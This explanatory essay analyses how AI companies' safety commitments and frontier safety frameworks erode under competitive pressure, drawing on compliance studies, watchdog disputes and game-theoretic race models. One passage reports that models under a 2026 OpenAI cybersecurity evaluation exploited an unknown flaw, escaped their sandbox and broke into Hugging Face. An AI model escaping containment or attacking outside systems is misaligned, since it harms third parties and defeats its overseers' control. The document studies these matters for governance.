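# Why AI governance commitments give way under competitive pressure

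## Stated and operational commitments, and the ways they come apart

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and habits that companies and governments use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of promises. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish ethical principles and safety policies, and governments pass laws, sign declarations and negotiate treaties. The promises with the highest stakes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which might help an attacker build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or act outside human control. Keeping such a promise takes time, staff and computing power. A company that commits these resources when its rivals don't may lose customers and investors, and a government may fear losing its military or economic lead.

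A stated commitment is a public promise, whether in a charter, policy, pledge, law or treaty. An operational commitment is a promise that an organisation has built into its procedures, budgets and decision rights, so that it changes what people there do. Many disputes about AI companies centre on whether a stated commitment ever became operational.

### From a value to a stopped launch

At its most general, the promise "we test dangerous models before release" expresses a value. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a similarly general statement by Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, who wrote that their company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". That statement doesn't rule out any particular launch, so staff who want to ship a model and staff who want to hold it back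 can both appeal to it.

A written rule has to name the models it covers and the consequence. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which is a frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI will not release a model that it rates "high" risk until safeguards are in place. At the higher "critical" rating, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate controls. The weak point of such rules is their wording. OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity mentions exploits "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the phrase left room for dispute even after OpenAI models had attacked another company, though his own plain reading was that the models had crossed the line (Nolan,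 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as a pause.

A company has to turn its rule into a procedure that specifies which tests to run, on which version of the model, and by when. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an update of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher recounts that a Google spokesperson first pointed to the older model's evaluations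 and later added that Google had run further tests, which confirmed that the new model was safe to launch. If Google did run those tests, it followed its procedure, but outsiders could not see that it had.

Safety work also needs reserved computing capacity, because it uses the same chips that train and serve models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Where managers do not set capacity aside, testers run fewer tests or finish them after the launch.

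Testers may also find a danger and lack the power to act on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear how many decisions reach either body. OpenAI also reports that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, so by its own account someone there can stop a launch. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most frameworks who had the final say or a veto.

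Even with all of this in place, outsiders have only the company's word that it is keeping its promise unless they can verify it. Verification requires test records, access to the model or an independent auditor. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero even on internal audit.

These levels differ greatly in cost, and organisations tend to adopt the least expensive ones first. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* cites a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1994 Fortune 1000. Most of the firms had adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but the firms varied widely in how far they put them into practice.

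### Decoupling

Sociologists call this pattern decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal policy from its daily practice. The classic account, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), explains why organisations have so many offices, programmes and rules that do little to coordinate the work. Outsiders regard such structures as proper, so adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they make the organisation work better. The structures then get in the way, since general rules fit particular cases badly and cost money. Abandoning them would forfeit legitimacy, and enforcing them strictly would document the inefficiency, so managers keep them but let daily work proceed separately. Managers leave goals vague (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), delegate to professionals, avoid data on results and turn inspection into a formality.

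In this account, an organisation's practice can diverge from its stated commitments without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan stressed that such organisations run on good faith and that staff work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. Their article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it offers propositions for others to test. They expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise and tighter control where customers can judge the product. Both conditions apply to an AI developer, because a customer can tell within an hour whether a model writes good code but can hardly tell at all whether it has made a catastrophe more likely.

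In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a framework with an unusually clear threshold. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, even though the model scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes as a campaigner, and if xAI's interpretation is right, the company broke no rule. Either way, xAI went ahead with the first launch that tested the threshold.

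Competition is only one possible cause of gaps between policy and practice. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh, 2021) lists misaligned incentives as one of six causes; the others include the complexity of AI's effects, the divide between disciplines and the way companies distribute responsibility. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) adds that a gap can start with individual employees whose mandates are unclear and whose performance targets leave out ethics. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure unless other evidence links the two.

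Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to gaps between policy and practice had hidden a more common and more consequential problem, means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. They expected such organisations to grow more complex, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. According to *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, the problem occurs especially in fields where practices, causes and results are hard to observe. That description fits the prevention of rare disasters rather well.

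In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in a locked-down environment on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. At least for the unreleased model, OpenAI was doing what "we test dangerous models before release" describes, but the test harmed a third party. California's attorney general has since sued, alleging that the company chose to test in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, though no court has ruled on the claim. The policy partly achieved its purpose, because OpenAI learned what the models could do and tightened its controls. But an auditor who checked only whether testing had taken place would have passed the company. OpenAI needed a better test, rather than the enforcement that would have been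 the remedy at xAI if the threshold applied.

### Non-performance, reinterpretation and revision

A promise can fail in three ways, and each leaves different evidence. The most obvious is non-performance, where the promiser does not do what it promised. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2025, xAI had a draft made up largely of placeholders, and Gallagher notes that it produced a fuller version six months after its deadline.

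A company can change what a commitment requires by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode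 said the text was not ambiguous. The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's position, because the clarification appeared in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

Developers can weaken a commitment by revising its text. Some revisions are large and public, like Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause, while others change only a phrase. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates"; the later text has only "historical rates", and the accompanying announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Of 306 changes that Zhu traced to an existing commitment, 75% weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' own accounts did not specifically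 identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Zhu counted 173 newly added commitments separately, and including them in the denominator lowers the weakened share to just under half. Language models did much of the coding, and no human independent of Zhu checked it. Zhu draws no conclusion about the companies' motives. Companies have honest reasons to revise their commitments, since a rule from 2023 may rest on a test that no longer measures anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also records that several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment in 2025.

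Revising a commitment complicates measuring compliance, because a company can close the gap between what it promises and what it does by promising less. Suppose a company promises to test every model before release and tests six out of ten, so its compliance rate is 60%. If it then promises to test only "major" releases, and those six were the major ones, the same tests count as 100% compliance.

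A gap at one date does not by itself show a retreat. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18% against standards drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. A framework could get that score because it was weak from the start, because it had improved from something worse, or because the company had weakened it. Showing a retreat in promises requires versions of the text from two dates, while showing a retreat in conduct requires records of what the company did at both dates, which are much scarcer.

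### Who can enforce a promise

The promises come in several legal forms, and who can act on a breach depends on the form.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles | Companies, professional bodies, governments | No one formally; employees, customers and the press can protest |
| Frontier safety frameworks | An AI developer, for itself | The developer; a regulator where a law refers to the framework |
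| Government-brokered pledges | Companies, at a government's invitation | The host government, by publicity, unless a law adds a penalty |
| Laws | Legislatures | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, within the powers the law gives them |
| Treaties | States | Other parties, by protest, sanctions or withdrawal; a court or inspectorate only if the parties set one up |

Voluntary safety frameworks have begun to acquire some legal force, though companies still write them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from misleading the public about their compliance, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to send their framework and each update to the EU's AI Office. Johnston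 described the minimum SB 53 requires as adopting a plan of one's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". California does require a published justification for any material change, but as Zhu points out, neither jurisdiction requires a list of what changed.

Laws also have limited scope. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July attack fell outside SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed after vetoing a broader bill. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied on an older prohibition of "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. A law can also produce decoupling. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies set up committees and paperwork that satisfy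 a regulator without materially changing what they do.

### Are principles useless?

Luke Munn argued in 2023 that AI ethics principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He called them meaningless because terms like "fairness" are too broad to settle a case. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, had already counted at least 84 sets of principles and argued that their agreement hid deep political and normative disagreement. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) summarises the complaint about isolation: engineers learn little ethics in their training and work in settings where it rarely comes up. Munn called the principles toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them, and he thought companies often used them as a substitute for regulation. Mittelstadt similarly argued that AI developers have no common duty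 like a doctor's duty to patients, and no comparable legal and professional accountability. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) adds that companies' ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects.

Defenders of published principles accept much of this but argue that the principles are still useful to people who did not write them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) credits principles with driving critique and playing a fundamental role in the development of EU and US regulation. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors test a system against the company's declared principles before deployment. Employees can threaten to leave if the company breaches its principles, and civil society can hold the company to what it published, though *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) expects less from principles that serve mainly as public relations.

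The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives the defenders some support. The Midas Project based its accusation on OpenAI's own written commitments, which SB 53 had made legally enforceable. But those commitments came from a safety framework that specified risk levels and consequences. It is hard to imagine basing the same accusation on a promise to serve humanity, so Munn's charge that the broader principles are meaningless largely stands. The case had shown little about whether such commitments would be enforced by the time of Nolan's report that February, when the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

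## How far companies have done what they promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous behaviour before release (a practice called red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

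*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looks for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

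Scores varied just as widely between commitments. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, 64% on public reporting and 35% on red-teaming. They did worst on protecting model weights, at 17%.

### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. The signatories promised to keep their weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues scored each part of this promise separately. They gave credit only for measures that a company described as applying to the weights themselves, and none for general statements about cloud security.

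| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| Ten others | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI got its point for access because it had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic had also described access-management tools, but it got no point because it hadn't specifically stated in its safety framework that they restricted access to weights. Anthropic probably did restrict access, since the weights are its most valuable asset, but hadn't published that it did.

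Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results, and the difference comes from how they count Palantir. They gave the company all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The 16 companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (23%) with those three included, and 8 (17%) without them. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 8 of 45, or 18%, which is probably the fairest figure.

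Default points also inflate some other scores. Half the signatories got full marks for watermarking because they made no models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. But seven of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed scores came by default.

### What a zero means

A score of zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it but published nothing, described its work too vaguely, or put the description on a page that the search missed. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers accepted only what companies had released themselves, so a leak or a newspaper investigation could not change a score.

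Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about security, because a detailed account of their defences would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one developer had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points on model weights. The others could presumably have disclosed as much at little risk.

A point doesn't prove compliance either. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards simply because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues consistently credited a constructive step even where the company's other conduct worked against it, so a high score can coexist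 with serious harm.

The wording of the commitments made compliance harder to judge. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Some phrases, such as "advancing privacy", set no standard that a company could clearly fail. Companies also interpreted the text in their own favour, as described in the previous section. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

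An earlier check using a different method reached similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and reports from outsiders. The low average for rewarding such reports, 34%, is therefore unlikely to be due only to a faulty document search, though Heikkilä also relied largely on what companies chose to tell her.

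Neither check provides a baseline. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies as they were before July 2023, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the commitments changed their behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the difference is a selection effect, because the companies already willing to comply are the ones that sign.

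### The Seoul pledge

At least part of what companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen companies, about half of which had signed the White House commitments, promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Ten of the twelve companies were among the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, signed later.

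METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, includes six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. On a strict count that excludes IBM and Samsung, ten of the original sixteen signatories had done what they promised. Four of the six listed above were also original signatories, and they had published nothing.

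The Seoul summit had little to do with some of the ten companies' frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first framework to September 2023, eight months before the summit, and by August 2024 METR could already compare three companies' policies. Other companies were slow. xAI published its full framework six months late, and an earlier version of METR's list still showed NVIDIA as having no framework.

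Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the pledge to keep. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set none. Eight frameworks state conditions for halting development, and nine do so for halting deployment. A company can also change its framework after receiving credit for publishing it. Anthropic had revised its framework eight times by version 3.4, and five of the nine versions date from 2026.

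### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses how good the frameworks are, among other things. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company from A to F against absolute standards in the domains they knew. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

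| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
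| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means a company's preparations for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for this and had earned their grades mainly by publishing research and supporting outside researchers.

These grades are the judgements of seven experts, who could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Small differences between grades mean very little. xAI would have received a D- with another 0.05 points, and the institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

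Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group that disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. Two of the indicators also have little to do with whether companies keep their promises. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey and on the other for endorsing a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users decide which safety controls to build in.

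A reader who distrusts the reviewers can still use the evidence in the grading sheets, which record, for instance, which companies signed the Seoul pledge. But that evidence comes largely from what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It didn't try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because they reveal too little about it.

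The institute's entry on the Seoul pledge shows that self-reports can be misleading. It lists Meta and Anthropic as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. For Anthropic, at least, the institute took this from the company's own survey response. But the reviewers graded Meta's framework below those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a company that has promised less can more easily implement all of it.

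The index appears twice a year, so it should be better than a single survey at showing whether companies are retreating from their commitments. But the changes since winter 2025 are hard to interpret. The institute added two indicators on real-world harm, one covering major incidents and the other military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey. Its grade fell from D to F, but the company may have behaved worse, disclosed less or faced a harder test.

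### Weakened pauses and reassuring speeches

In their most serious finding, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided an earlier pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards are in place. In some cases the companies had made the promise depend on what competitors do. This finding rests on the companies' texts rather than on letter grades, so anyone can check it by comparing versions. It also fits Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks.

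One reviewer went further and argued that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates support this only in part. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, but version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the institute cites in its assessment, was already on METR's list in December 2025. If the reviewers are right that Google DeepMind dropped its pause terms in that version, it did so before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic's decision may have made later retreats easier to defend, but the index contains no evidence that rivals changed course because of it.

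The reviewers also found that the behaviour of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of what the companies said about safety. They contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's political conduct, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. Elon Musk had personally supported an earlier California bill, but xAI stayed largely silent on policy.

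These contrasts are awkward for the companies, but most aren't broken promises. An executive who warns about AI hasn't promised to support a particular bill, and a company can sincerely want regulation and still think a given law is badly drafted. The finding is better evidence that speeches are a poor guide to a company's conduct. The same caution applies to the support that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have expressed for a possible slowdown or pause. According to the institute, all three make that support conditional on several companies in several countries stopping at once under verifiable terms, and none has offered to go first.

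### Can any of these measures detect competition?

To show that competition weakened a commitment, researchers would need to see pressure rise and conduct change afterwards, and then rule out other causes. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure at one date, so their scores cannot show this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. One might expect the reverse if rivalry at the frontier simply eroded compliance. But the leading developers also publish more documents, and several of the commitments suit their business better, so the gap doesn't rule out an effect of competition.

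Companies apparently did most where disclosure helped them sell. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since developers want customers to know what their products can do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information about risks with the government and tested for every risk listed in the commitments. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. This pattern shows that incentives matter, but a company without competitors might have made the same choices.

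METR's record of the Seoul pledge has a similar limit. It shows whether a company published a safety framework and, through successive versions, when the text changed. The best-known frontier developers among the signatories all published one, but competition could weaken what the frameworks require without lowering the publication rate.

A fourth measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers first released in October 2023 and updated in May 2024. They score developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use in society. Wang and colleagues based their own method on it. Because the index is repeated, it can show companies becoming more secretive, as long as the indicators and the set of companies stay comparable. A fall in a developer's score is hard to interpret, because hiding training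 data would lower the score by the same amount whether the developer was keeping it from rivals or from copyright holders who could sue. Much of what the index covers is also information that companies never promised to release.

The AI Safety Index comes closest to providing evidence about competition, because its reviewers point to safety rules that companies have made conditional on their rivals' behaviour. A company that publishes such a condition acknowledges that competition may affect what it does. The index's grades add nothing to that evidence, and the condition doesn't show that the company has ever used it.

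## Why competition raises the price of keeping a promise

A company that makes its safety rules conditional on rivals' behaviour presumably expects those rules to cost it more when rivals press ahead. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much rivals' behaviour can change that cost.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready, and suppose it cares only about money. Keeping the promise costs C, which covers both the safety work and the business lost during the delay. If the company breaks the promise, someone detects the breach with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty L. It also suffers a reputational loss, R. The company keeps its promise if

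C ≤ pL + R

If p is 0.5, L is $100 million and R is $150 million, breaking the promise costs $200 million on average. If rivals keep releasing models during the delay, C is $400 million and the company breaks its promise. If the rivals stop too, the company loses few customers, so C is only $80 million and the company, with the same values and safety staff, keeps its promise.

Better detection alone would not make the promise worth keeping at the higher cost. Even if every breach were detected, breaking the promise would cost only $250 million. At the original detection rate, a legislature would have to raise the penalty fivefold, to $500 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference.

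The formula treats the reputational loss as certain, which fits a company that openly revises its rules. If customers punish only detected breaches, the cost of breaking the promise falls to $125 million, but both outcomes stay the same. R may also shrink when every developer breaks the same promise, because disappointed customers then have no better developer to switch to.

### Two games with one payoff changed

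Each rival faces the same calculation, so how much a company loses by keeping its promise depends on what the others do. Two standard games from game theory describe the possibilities. In the tables below, A and B are developers that have each promised to hold back dangerous models. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
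|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks its promise | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks its promise | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by breaking its promise, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both break their promises and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got by keeping them. An inspector who proved to A that B was keeping its promise would not help, because A would then know that it could get 5 by breaking its own.

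The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the payoff for breaking the promise alone is 2 instead of 5. A therefore does best by doing whatever B does, and should keep its promise if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to keep its own. Assurance that B will keep its promise is enough to get A to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs.

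*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to something in these tables. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so and when they gain a lot from both keeping their promises (the 3s). They are also more likely to cooperate when a developer loses little by being the only one to keep its promise (the 0), gains little by being the only one to break it (the 5 or the 2), and does badly if both break their promises (the 1s). For instance, if keeping its promise alone left A with −2 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, A would have to be 75% sure that B would keep its promise before keeping its own.

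Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI, expected cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, because each then has more to gain from a shortcut. They were more hopeful about developers that deal with each other repeatedly, because one that breaks a promise today may face retaliation later. That threat lowers the reward for breaking promises and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by cooperating if the others do too.

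Which game are AI developers actually playing? *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the answer depends on how dangerous they think the race is. In its model, two sides decide whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side wins the race and controls its AI, it gains W. But with probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a catastrophe of size D. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if

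q < W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is above 10%. According to the post, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

This formula doesn't include the damage from losing the race. That is a partial answer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because a country a few months behind might never catch up. But his worry still matters in a stag hunt, because each side needs more assurance before it will hold back when defeat would be worse.

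The argument is weaker when the two sides disagree about the danger. Each side acts on its own estimate of q, so a company that puts the risk at 2% may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival is in a stag hunt. One commenter also pointed out that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

### Promises that fall due later

The tables leave out time, but developers usually make safety promises years before they have to keep them. A developer might promise in 2023 to pause if its models become dangerous. The promise requires almost no sacrifice that year, and it immediately helps the company recruit cautious researchers and reassure governments. By the time a model becomes dangerous, the company has already had those benefits, and only the sacrifice of pausing remains.

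Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that makes sense in advance no longer makes sense when it is time to carry it out. The company in the opening illustration could sincerely promise to pause when it expected a cost of $80 million, then face a cost of $400 million when the promise fell due. If it misjudged how fast its rivals would move, it made a forecasting error. But if it could have foreseen the higher cost, the promise was time-inconsistent from the start, and the company needed to bind itself before the cost rose, for example by signing a contract or supporting a law with real penalties.

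*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why a company might want to be bound by a commitment. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

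A firm's promise can slow the race only if rivals believe it. If they expect the firm to abandon the promise once keeping it puts the firm at a disadvantage, they have no reason to slow down, even before anyone breaks it. Anthropic later cited a similar collective-action problem when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

### How safety falls in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, widely cited model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

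A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, teams can differ by up to 2 points in skill, while dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point.

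Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects cancel, so neither team gains by cutting safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

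If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and the overall probability of disaster rises to 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it took more, a rival that took none would overtake it. The probability of disaster rises again, to 5/12.

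Public information makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and in this case the added danger outweighs the added safety. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 and both know it, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75, and the risk would have been 25%. But if the second team's capability were 0.4, a leader that knew this could take every precaution and still stay ahead, and the risk would be zero.

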